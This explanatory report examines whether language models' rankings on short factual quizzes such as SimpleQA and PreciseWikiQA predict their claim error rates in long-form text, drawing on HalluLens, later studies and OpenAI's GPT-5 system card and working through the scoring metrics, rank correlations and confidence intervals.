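# Do short-form accuracy rankings predict factual error rates in long-form text?

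## How quizzes and long texts are scored for factual accuracy

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes state things that are not true. Researchers measure how often this happens in two main ways. In a short-form test, models answer factual questions that each have one short correct answer. In a long-form test, they write paragraphs, such as a biography or a description of a virus, and a checker goes through the text claim by claim. Models can be ranked by their scores on either kind of test.

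A model that answers more trivia questions correctly than another might also write biographies with fewer errors, because without a search engine it relies on the same stored knowledge for both tasks. It would be convenient if quiz rankings could stand in for long-form ones, since quizzes cost far less to run. But "more correct" and "fewer errors" each have several definitions in current use, and two models can change places when the definition changes.

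### Scoring short answers

The standard example of a short-form test is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. Human trainers wrote questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Every question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers matched. The finished set has 4,326 questions. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% are still faulty, mostly because the wording is ambiguous or reputable sources disagree.

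Trainers also looked at four answers from OpenAI's own models and could keep a question only if at least one of the four was wrong. SimpleQA is therefore deliberately hard, and a 60% error rate on it does not mean that a model gets 60% of everyday questions wrong.

The grader, which judges whether each answer is correct, can be a model or a person. Here it is a version of ChatGPT with written instructions. It compares each answer with the reference answer and assigns one of three labels. "Correct" means the answer contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. "Incorrect" means something in the answer contradicts the reference, even if the answer is hedged. "Not attempted", also called abstention, means the answer neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it, as with "I don't know".

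Three fractions follow from these labels:

- accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- error per question = incorrect answers / all questions
- error among attempts = incorrect answers / (correct + incorrect answers)

A hypothetical model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and declines the other 30. Its accuracy is 40%, its error rate across all questions is 30%, and its error rate among attempted questions is 30/70, or about 43%. The same model is then told to guess whenever it is unsure, and 5 of its 30 guesses are correct.

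| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Accuracy | Error per question | Error among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Guesses when unsure | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45% | 55% | 55% |

The model's knowledge has not changed, but its accuracy has gone up and it now gives nearly twice as many wrong answers. Publicity often calls one or another of these fractions the "hallucination rate", so the label means little unless the publisher states the numerator and the denominator.

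Wei and colleagues combine accuracy with the share of attempts that were correct, using the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. They concede that a model with an F-score below 50% can raise it by guessing whenever it is at least half sure. They also suggest an alternative that awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and minus *p* for a wrong one. At *p* = 1, the cautious version of the invented model earns 10 points and the guessing version loses 10. Someone has to choose *p*, and the right value depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

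Real models differ in this way too. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut OpenAI's set to 1,000 questions after finding wrong reference answers and a lot of repetition (119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded). They then tested 13 models on the cleaned set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted almost every question and had an accuracy of 55.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 declined nearly two thirds of the questions and had an accuracy of 19.2%. On the questions each model attempted, their error rates were similar, at 44.1% for Gemini and 45.9% for Claude. But because Claude declined so often, it gave only about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions asked, compared with about 44 for Gemini.

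These scores illustrate the measures but do not show how accurate current models are. Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on the same questions a few months later. The scores also apply only to models working from memory. When Haas and colleagues let models use tools such as web search, their scores were nearly perfect.

Testers can also instruct models not to abstain. The research group Epoch AI runs these questions on new models and publishes their accuracy. On the bare questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has therefore told every model that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and abstention has fallen below 1% on average. With almost no abstentions, error per question and error among attempts both nearly equal 100%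 minus accuracy, so models rank in practically the same order on all three fractions. However, the score no longer reflects how a model behaves when it isn't told to guess.

### Scoring long texts

A biography may contain dozens of statements, some true and some not, and the model selects which ones to include, so there is no single right answer to compare it with. Scoring usually takes four steps: extracting the claims, finding evidence for each, judging each claim against the evidence, and combining the verdicts into a score.

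In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that later work followed. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Human annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse to score because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Other annotators then compared every fact with the English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography's score is the share of its facts that are supported, and a system's FActScore is the average over its biographies. The average excludes responses in which the system declined to write a biography.

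Small choices in the last step can change a score substantially. The published percentages show that irrelevant facts stay in the denominator. PerplexityAI, a search-based system that often copied loosely related material, scored 71.5%, but would have scored about 85% without the irrelevant facts (own calculation from the published label shares).

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to check whether they support each fact. The best variant for each system produced overall scores within two percentage points of the human ones. Its verdicts on individual facts were less reliable, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average.

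The other founding method dates from 2024 and covers a much wider range of topics. It consists of LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics written by GPT-4, and a grader called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain why the wider evidence helps in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty might correctly say that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore would mark the claim as unsupported if it checked only Flaherty's Wikipedia page, which doesn't mention it.

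A claim such as "the film was directed by Taylor Hackford" is useless as a web search query unless it names the film. SAFE therefore adds two steps after extraction. A language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, then decides whether it is relevant to the prompt. For each relevant claim, the model writes search queries (five by default), reads the results and judges whether they support the claim.

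To test automatic graders, Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access check 786 facts from biographies. FActScore agreed with the human majority on 70% of the facts and SAFE on 84%. Their own grader, which tries Wikipedia first and searches the web only for what Wikipedia does not support, reached 89%. A grader that is wrong about one claim in six can still rank models properly if its mistakes are spread evenly across them, but not if they fall mostly on models that write about obscure subjects or in a certain style.

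Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that its relevance check threw out 11% of the claims, more than half of which were relevant. Their own grader, VeriScore, skips this check and extracts only claims that evidence could in principle confirm or refute, leaving out opinions and figures of speech. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) still uses both of the older tools, FActScore and SAFE.

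VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search results either contradict it or fail to confirm it, so an unsupported claim is not always false. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from many kinds of model output with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted under 3%. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, often because the search results did not mention some part of the claim.

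### Precision, recall at K and F1 at K

Let *S* be the number of supported claims in a response and *N* the number of unsupported ones. Then:

- precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)
- recall at K = *S* / *K*, capped at 1
- F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K), or 0 if *S* = 0

The claim error rate is the share of checked claims that the grader judged false or unsupported. The rate equals 1 minus precision if a source counts all unsupported claims as errors, but it will be lower, sometimes much lower, if the source counts only contradicted claims.

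A model can score well on precision by writing only two safe sentences. Recall is meant to correct for this. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines ideal recall as the share of all relevant true facts that the response includes. But nobody can list every true fact about Mary I of England. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes the workaround introduced with SAFE, which is to choose a number *K* of supported claims beyond which a reader no longer cares about getting more.

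Here is an invented paragraph about an invented person. *Ilse Marwick was a Scottish botanist, born in Dundee in 1902. She studied at the University of Glasgow, joined two expeditions to Greenland, described 14 species of moss and married the painter Tom Hale in 1931.*

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marwick was Scottish | Confirms | Supported |
| Marwick was a botanist | Confirms | Supported |
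| Her birthplace was Dundee | Confirms | Supported |
| Her birth year was 1902 | Confirms | Supported |
| She studied at the University of Glasgow | Names Edinburgh instead | Unsupported |
| She joined two expeditions to Greenland | Confirms | Supported |
| She described 14 species of moss | Gives no number | Unsupported |
| She married the painter Tom Hale in 1931 | Confirms | Supported |

Six of the eight claims are supported, so precision is 0.75 and the claim error rate is 25%. Counting only contradicted claims as errors would give a rate of 12.5%. With *K* set to 12, recall is 6/12 = 0.5 and F1 is 0.6.

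Precision also depends on how finely the grader divides the text into claims. If the grader split the last claim into three (she married Tom Hale, Hale was a painter, the wedding took place in 1931), eight of ten claims would be supported, and precision would rise to 0.80 with no change to the text.

Suppose another model writes a longer piece on Marwick with 20 claims, 12 of them supported. Its precision is 0.60, so a larger share of its claims are unsupported than in the short paragraph. But its recall at *K* = 12 is 1, which gives it an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.6 for the short paragraph. If *K* is 6 instead, the short paragraph also has full recall, and its F1 rises to 0.86 while the longer piece's stays at 0.75.

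*K* has no agreed value. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that models produce in each subject area. *FactAlign* (2024) uses 100 for LongFact and, following SAFE's procedure, adds to each prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible. A ranking by F1 at 100 therefore rewards models for writing a lot, so it is not a ranking by error rate. FActScore ignores refusals, whereas F1 at K scores them zero, as it does any response with no supported claims.

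### Comparing two rankings

The usual way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, written ρ (rho). List the models, give each its rank on both tests, and call the difference between a model's two ranks *d*. For *n* models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

It equals 1 when the two tests order the models identically and −1 when the orders are reversed. A value near 0 means that the orders have nothing to do with each other. (When models tie, each takes the average of the ranks they share, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks.)

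| Model | Quiz accuracy | Rank | Biography precision | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 90% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 2 | 94% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 40% | 3 | 85% | 3 | 0 |
| D | 30% | 4 | 80% | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences in this toy example add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Ranking four models at random would give a ρ of 0.8 or more one time in six, so a correlation means little unless the reader knows how many models were ranked.

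The published SimpleQA Verified table can be used to test the formula by comparing different scores from the same quiz. Across the 13 models, the accuracy ranking has a correlation of ρ = 0.61 with the ranking by error among attempts (lowest error first), but only ρ = −0.09 with the ranking by error per question (own calculations). The answers, questions and grader are the same in both comparisons, yet knowing which models got the most right reveals almost nothing about which gave the fewest wrong answers. Anyone asking whether a quiz predicts errors in long text therefore has to specify which quiz score they mean.

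Spearman's coefficient also compares only the order of the models, so even a perfect correlation would not let anyone convert a quiz score into an error rate for long texts. If four models get 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of quiz questions wrong, and 4%, 5%, 6% and 7% of the claims in their biographies are unsupported, ρ is 1 even though the quiz percentages are ten times as high. Gaps of that size do occur. GPT-4o answered 61% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly in tests by Wei and colleagues, while Zhao and colleagues found only about 5.5% of the claims in its 100-word biographies unsupported.

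Wei and colleagues warn that SimpleQA measures factuality only for short questions with a single verifiable answer, and that whether this ability goes along with writing long, fact-filled responses "remains an open research question". OpenAI's public announcement, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), repeats the warning. The year before, Min and colleagues had found that facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning in all three systems they studied. This gives a reason to doubt that short-form scores predict long-form accuracy, since a test made up of one-line answers cannot detect this decline.

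## Short and long tests built from the same encyclopedia

SimpleQA and the biography tests differ not only in answer length but also in the subjects they cover and the evidence their graders consult. Giving the same models a quiz and a set of essay prompts on the same body of knowledge allows a cleaner comparison. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, April 2025), from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested 13 models on short questions (PreciseWikiQA) and on prompts that call for at least a paragraph (LongWiki), both built from Wikipedia.

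### How the two tests work

Both tests are built from GoodWiki, a collection of 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages. Bang and colleagues sorted the pages into ten levels by how central each is in Wikipedia's network of links, assuming that central subjects also appear more often in models' training text. For the short test, they drew 5,000 pages, 500 from each level. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote a question about one section of each page, then answered it from that section in a separate step. The team dropped questions with answers longer than ten words. One of the remaining questions was who played flute on "Living in the Material World". Human annotators checked 250 of the reference answers and found 97.2% of them correct.

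Llama 3.1 70B also graded the quiz. It identified the answers that declined the question, then labelled the rest correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Incorrect and unverifiable answers both counted as errors. It was right about 97% of the time on abstention and 96% on correctness.

LongWiki has 250 prompts, such as "Describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion." The same Llama model wrote them, and the team discarded any that the model could answer in fewer than four sentences. The models under test could write up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama 3.1 70B set aside refusals. Llama 3.1 405B then split the remaining answers into claims and compared each claim with five short passages from Wikipedia. As in VeriScore, a claim counted as unsupported if the evidence contradicted it or didn't settle it.

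Bang and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a statement that doesn't fit what a model saw in training. They use Wikipedia as a proxy for the training data. An answer that was right in 2023 but is wrong today would not count as a hallucination. In practice, though, both tests measure agreement with Wikipedia, so their rankings can be compared.

### What the 13 models scored

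The table gives Bang and colleagues' results in percent, averaged over three runs and sorted by quiz accuracy. All the models date from 2024, so the results don't describe current models.

| Model | Quiz: accuracy | Quiz: declined | Quiz: error among attempts | Long: precision | Long: declined | Long: F1 at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 4.1 | 45.2 | 71.0 | 0.1 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 0.7 | 60.0 |
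| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6 | 56.8 | 26.8 | 56.9 | 8.9 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.1 | 52.0 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 13.5 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.6 | 19.2 | 68.3 | 51.6 | 1.7 | 56.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | 24.2 | 1.1 | 75.5 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.0 | 56.7 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.5 | 22.9 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18.4 | 15.9 | 78.1 | 52.8 | 0.5 | 60.1 |
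| Claude 3 Haiku | 17.7 | 63.6 | 51.3 | 65.2 | 8.7 | 58.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.3 | 7.8 | 81.2 | 39.5 | 0.1 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.7 | 13.9 | 85.2 | 44.5 | 0.5 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 83.1 | 48.4 | 45.4 | 22.7 | 51.0 |

GPT-4o has both the highest accuracy and the highest precision, but the two rankings differ below it. The next table lists each model's rank on both measures, using the published figures to two decimals, and the squared difference between the ranks.

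| Model | Accuracy rank | Precision rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 7 | −5 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5 | 8 | −3 | 9 |
| Mistral Nemo | 6 | 13 | −7 | 49 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 | 2 | 8 | 64 |
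| Mistral 7B | 11 | 12 | −1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Sum | | | | 186 |

With *n* = 13, the bottom of Spearman's formula is 13 × (169 − 1) = 2,184. So

ρ = 1 − (6 × 186) / 2,184 = 1 − 0.511 = 0.49

Thirteen models form 78 pairs, and in 52 of them the model with the higher quiz accuracy also had the higher precision (own calculation). Choosing between two of these models on quiz accuracy alone would therefore have picked the more precise writer two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

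Other pairings of scores give different values. The nine below were calculated for this report from the 13 models' scores, with error rates ranked from lowest to highest.

| Quiz ranking | Long-form precision | Long-form recall at 32 | Long-form F1 at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Error among attempts | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Error per question | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

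The pattern makes sense because accuracy and recall at 32 both rise when a model has learned more facts and states more of them, while neither error rates nor precision measures how much a model gets right in total. If the pattern holds, a quiz's error rate is a better guide to mistakes in long text than its accuracy, but 13 models are too few to establish this.

### How uncertain a correlation from 13 models is

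Suppose the 13 models are a random sample from a large population of similar ones. Another sample would give a different ρ, and a 95% interval indicates how different. The usual method converts ρ to a quantity *z* whose sampling error roughly follows a bell curve, works out the interval there, and converts its ends back:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), with a standard error of about 1 / √(*n* − 3)

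For ρ = 0.489, *z* is 0.535. The standard error is 1/√10, or 0.316, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give values of *z* from −0.085 to 1.155. Converted back, the interval for ρ runs from about −0.1 to 0.8. (Statisticians derived the formula for ordinary correlations, and ranks need a slightly wider interval, but at this size the difference hardly matters.)

The interval is very wide. If the true value were −0.1, the quiz would be useless for predicting which model writes more precisely, while at 0.8 it would be a decent stand-in. For pairs of models, the interval runs from picking the more precise one slightly less often than a coin toss would to picking it about four times in five. If the two rankings were unrelated, a coefficient at least this far from zero, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

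The intervals are also too wide to distinguish the pairings. The interval for error among attempts against precision (0.62) is about 0.1 to 0.9, which overlaps almost completely with the interval for accuracy. A correlation of 0.49 would have an interval of about 0.16 to 0.72 with 30 models and about 0.32 to 0.63 with 100. At that correlation, excluding zero would take about 17 models.

With only 13 models, removing one can also change the correlation between accuracy and precision considerably. It falls to 0.35 without GPT-4o and rises to 0.62 without Claude 3 Haiku (own calculations, 12 models each). The interval, though already wide, is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes 13 independent draws and the models come from only six developers. Four of the models are Llamas that share much of their training.

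Noise in the scores is a smaller problem. Across three runs, the standard deviation averaged about 0.6 percentage points for accuracy and about 1 for precision. Some adjacent models are closer than that. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B differ by 0.03 points in precision, and the models ranked 7th to 11th on accuracy all lie within 1.6 points of one another, so Haiku, in 10th place, could easily have been 8th. Its 2nd place in precision is much more secure, because it leads the third-placed model by more than eight points.

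### Which models change places, and how often they decline

Haiku and Mistral Nemo together account for 113 of the 186 points in the sum of squared differences. Out of 100 quiz questions, Haiku declined to answer 64, got 18 right and got 19 wrong (figures are rounded). Nemo declined one, got 24 right and got 75 wrong. Nemo ranks four places above Haiku on accuracy, even though it gave about four times as many wrong answers.

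On LongWiki, where Haiku declined under 9% of the prompts and Nemo none, about 65% of Haiku's claims had support in Wikipedia, compared with 38% of Nemo's. Part of Haiku's jump in rank is an artefact of scoring, because abstaining lowers quiz accuracy. Ranking the models by their quiz error rate among attempted questions moves Haiku from 10th to 6th and Nemo from 6th to 9th, but each is still four places from its precision rank. Some other difference between the formats must explain the remaining gap. One candidate is how much each model chooses to write, since Haiku's recall at 32 was the second lowest of the 13 models.

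The two 70-billion-parameter Llamas make a cleaner comparison because they are the same size. The newer one, Llama 3.3, declined 20% of quiz questions, while Llama 3.1 declined 52%. Answering more questions raised accuracy from 30% to 40%, but it also raised wrong answers from 18% of questions to 40%. In LongWiki, Llama 3.3 almost never declined, and its precision was about a point lower than Llama 3.1's. Llama 3.3 therefore ranks second on quiz accuracy but seventh on LongWiki precision, two places below Llama 3.1.

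GPT-4o ranked first on both the quiz and the long prompts while declining only 4% of quiz questions and almost no long prompts. Its first place on both lists depends on how the quiz is scored, however. Among the questions each model attempted, GPT-4o made more errors than Llama 3.1 405B or Llama 3.1 70B, both of which declined more than half the quiz.

Llama 3.1 8B shows that a model can be cautious on short questions and still make many unsupported claims in long answers. It declined 83% of the quiz questions and gave only about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions, the fewest of any model. Yet it answered 77% of the long prompts, and more than half of its claims were unsupported.

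Models that declined more short questions also tended to decline more long prompts (rank correlation ρ = 0.95, own calculation, 13 models). The rates differed, though. Haiku declined 64% of short questions and 9% of long prompts, and Claude 3 Sonnet declined 57% and 7%. A model can usually say something in response to a long prompt, so it starts writing even if it would have declined a short question about one of the harder details. Its abstention rate on short questions doesn't show whether it then leaves that detail out or makes it up.

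Even within a model family, a better quiz score did not always come with more precise long-form writing. Mistral Nemo is larger than Mistral 7B and more accurate on the quiz, but less precise in long text. The same is true of Claude 3 Sonnet compared with Haiku. Both pairs, from Bang and colleagues' own table, are exceptions to their remark that larger models in a family have higher precision than smaller ones.

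### Whether the design bends the result

The two tests use different selections of pages from the same source. The quiz covers all ten levels of obscurity, while LongWiki uses only the five least obscure, with 50 prompts from each. LongWiki excludes the more obscure half because models might decline so many of those prompts that little text would remain to grade.

This mismatch probably makes the two rankings look less alike than they would on matching pages. Llama and Claude models declined most often on obscure questions, which lowered their quiz accuracy, and LongWiki has no such prompts. A quiz limited to the easier levels would likely have moved Haiku and Sonnet up, closer to their places in the precision ranking. Adding obscure prompts to LongWiki instead might have cut some of GPT-4o's lead in precision, because it made more errors on obscure questions and seldom declined them.

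A second concern is that long-form precision excludes refused prompts. A model that declines the prompts it knows least about is graded only on the easier ones. This favours Llama 3.1 8B most, followed by the other two Llama 3.1 models and the two Claudes. Giving every refused prompt a precision of zero, the harshest treatment, barely changes the correlation between accuracy and precision (from 0.49 to 0.47) but lowers the correlation for error among attempts from 0.62 to 0.27 (own calculations, 13 models).

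Scoring a refusal as zero is too harsh, since a refusal contains no false claims. But the drop is a reason for caution about the 0.62. Error among attempts and long-form precision both ignore refusals, which may explain some of their agreement without any shared ability.

The grader checks claims only against Wikipedia passages from the page the prompt was based on and from pages whose titles contain names in the prompt. Bang and colleagues had annotators check 500 claims by hand, and the automatic verdict matched the annotators' 76.8% of the time. In 15.4% of cases, Wikipedia contained relevant evidence that the search had missed, and 5% of claims could not be settled from Wikipedia.

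A model therefore loses precision when it adds true details from books or news reports. If better-informed models do this more often, the rule lowers the correlation with quiz accuracy. Random grading mistakes would also lower it by scrambling the rankings. The rule also makes error rates look worse than they are. On LongWiki, 29% of GPT-4o's claims count as unsupported, against the 5.5% that Zhao and colleagues found in its short biographies with a grader that could also search the web. Shorter answers and different subjects will explain part of that gap.

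Other features of the design raise the agreement between the two rankings. One Llama model wrote the questions for both tests, and Llama models graded both. Two of those graders, Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, were also among the 13 models tested. If a Llama grader is lenient towards text that resembles its own, the Llama models gain in both rankings. Drawing both tests from one encyclopedia also raises agreement, because a model that learned Wikipedia thoroughly has an advantage in each. Rankings from a general trivia quiz and a set of essays on medicine would presumably agree less.

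Some of these biases raise the estimate and others lower it, and nobody has measured most of them. They are no good reason to move the estimate far from 0.49, but they widen a range that was already wide.

### Later studies that used both tests

Some later papers used only one of the two tests, so their results cannot show whether short-form rankings predict long-form error rates. *GRAD* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce errors during text generation, uses PreciseWikiQA but not LongWiki. Li and colleagues evaluated their training method on LongWiki but not PreciseWikiQA.

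Two papers from 2026 report both. Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, studied diffusion language models, which start from a masked or noisy text and fill in all of it over many steps, instead of writing from left to right one token at a time. They compared these with ordinary models of similar size and replaced the Llama graders with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, wanted to know whether signs of a model's uncertainty reveal its errors. They ran three older models on 2,000 short questions and 2,000 long prompts, with a Llama grader. Neither paper set out to compare the two rankings, but their tables make it possible (own calculations throughout):

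| Study | Number of models | Accuracy and precision | Accuracy and F1 at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | 13 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Guo and Tan, base models | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Guo and Tan, instruction-tuned models | 7 | −0.07 | 0.82 |
| Agnimo and colleagues | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

The individual cases are more informative than the coefficients, because each coefficient is based on only a few models. If two tests are unrelated, four models will still fall into the same order on both by chance one time in 24, and three models will fall into exactly reversed order one time in six. Even with seven models, the interval around the coefficient of −0.07 runs from about −0.8 to 0.7.

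Guo and Tan's base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, ranked in the same order on accuracy and precision. Llama 3 8B came first on both, followed by Qwen2.5 7B, then the diffusion models Dream 7B and LLaDA 8B. Their quiz accuracies were all low, between 4% and 10%. They declined to answer between 18% and 29% of the questions, a much narrower spread than in HalluLens, so differences in caution were less likely to change the order.

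The agreement disappears after instruction tuning, in good part because of one model. The tuned version of Dream 7B was second to last on quiz accuracy but had the highest precision, 0.95, while no other model reached 0.40. It achieved this precision by writing almost nothing. Guo and Tan found that it declined nearly every long prompt or returned an empty answer. Its answers to all 250 prompts contained 23 claims, including the tautology that solitary bees are solitary, which the grader marked as supported. The tuned Qwen2.5 7B made 13,281 claims.

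Dream ranks last on F1 at 32, as a reader would probably rank it too, which partly explains why F1 agrees with quiz accuracy better than precision does in this group. But removing Dream raises the correlation between quiz accuracy and precision only to 0.26 (own calculation, 6 models). Of the remaining six, Ling-mini-2.0 had middling quiz accuracy, the lowest precision and the most claims per answer, with a median of 72.

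Guo and Tan's grader agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 84.3% of 300 long-form claims and 88% of 100 quiz answers. The 2025 and 2026 precision figures are not comparable because the prompts and graders differ, but each study used the same grader for all its models.

Agnimo and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, which were all already more than two years old. Mistral had the highest quiz accuracy at 13.5%, followed by Llama 2 13B at 12.6% and Llama 2 7B at 6.6%. In long text, Mistral had the lowest precision at 0.27, compared with 0.42 for Llama 2 13B and 0.37 for Llama 2 7B. It also made the most claims, about 39 per answer, compared with 19 for Llama 2 13B.

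Mistral's case closely resembles the earlier one. It declined to answer only 2% of Agnimo and colleagues' quiz questions, the lowest share of the three models. In HalluLens, a later version of the same model and the larger Nemo model were also among the least likely to decline, and they had the two lowest precision scores.

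## One developer's models on both kinds of test

AI developers also run both kinds of test on their own models, though they seldom publish the results together. OpenAI did so in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing report it released with GPT-5 in August. The report covers seven models. Two of them, gpt-5-thinking and o3, got almost the same share of SimpleQA questions right, at 55% and 54%. But when they wrote biographies, 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 24.2% of o3's.

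Five of the seven are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These are o3, the smaller o4-mini, their successors gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, and the still smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano. The other two, GPT-4o and its successor gpt-5-main, are faster and answer directly. The scores are for 2025 models, and OpenAI has released several newer generations since.

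### How OpenAI graded the long answers

The long-form test used FActScore's biography prompts and two sets of prompts from LongFact, one about specific objects, such as people or places, and the other about broad concepts. The models had no web access in the main comparison, so they had to rely on memory, as in the quiz.

OpenAI used o3 in place of the graders that came with these prompts, and o3 worked in two steps. First, it read the prompt and the answer and listed every factual claim relevant to the prompt, writing each as a sentence that makes sense alone and including repeated claims only once. In the instructions' worked example, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims, including that he is an attorney.

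In the second step, o3 received the claims in groups of ten, together with the original prompt and the full answer. It could search the web up to three times per claim, and it marked each claim true, false or unsure. o3 was told not to count an error if the evidence contradicted a claim as listed but not the answer it came from. It was also told to ignore remarks about what information is available online, so a model didn't lose points for writing that it could find no reliable information about someone.

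OpenAI reports the share of claims with errors but doesn't explain how it counts "unsure" verdicts. The instructions use "factual error" for contradicted claims, so OpenAI probably counts only claims marked false as errors. HalluLens counted both contradicted and unconfirmed claims as unsupported, which helps explain why GPT-4o's claim error rate is 5.6% in these biographies and 29% in LongWiki. OpenAI also doesn't report how many claims were checked or how many biographies each model declined to write.

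### Seven models on the quiz and in long text

The table lists the results in percent, sorted by quiz accuracy. The last three columns are claim error rates.

| Model | Quiz: accuracy | Quiz: error per question | Quiz: declined | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
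| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 31 | 58 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 7.8 |

OpenAI calls the quiz error figure a "hallucination rate" without stating its denominator. The table treats it as wrong answers divided by all questions, so the share of declined questions is what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers (own calculation).

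The long-form rates come from a bar chart, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The bars for the two most important models can be checked against the card's text. OpenAI reports there that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 on all three sets of prompts, and only one pairing of the bars fits. The other bars are matched to models by the order of the chart's legend. GPT-4o and gpt-5-main have similar rates, and swapping them would change each of the biography correlations below by at most 0.06.

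Sampling error alone could produce the one-point difference in accuracy between gpt-5-thinking and o3, even if OpenAI used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The difference in their error rates on biographies is far too large to attribute to sampling error. In a biography with 50 claims, gpt-5-thinking would make about two errors and o3 about twelve.

Quiz accuracy is also a poor predictor of the small GPT-5 models' biography error rates. On the quiz, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking answered 55%, but their biographies had the same error rate. The nano model had the lowest quiz accuracy, at 11%, but its biographies had a claim error rate of 7.8%, about a third of o3's.

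Mini and nano look better on the quiz when wrong answers are counted separately from declined questions. Both declined more than half the questions, and they gave fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than any of the other five models. Their error rates per question would have correctly predicted that they would do fairly well in long text.

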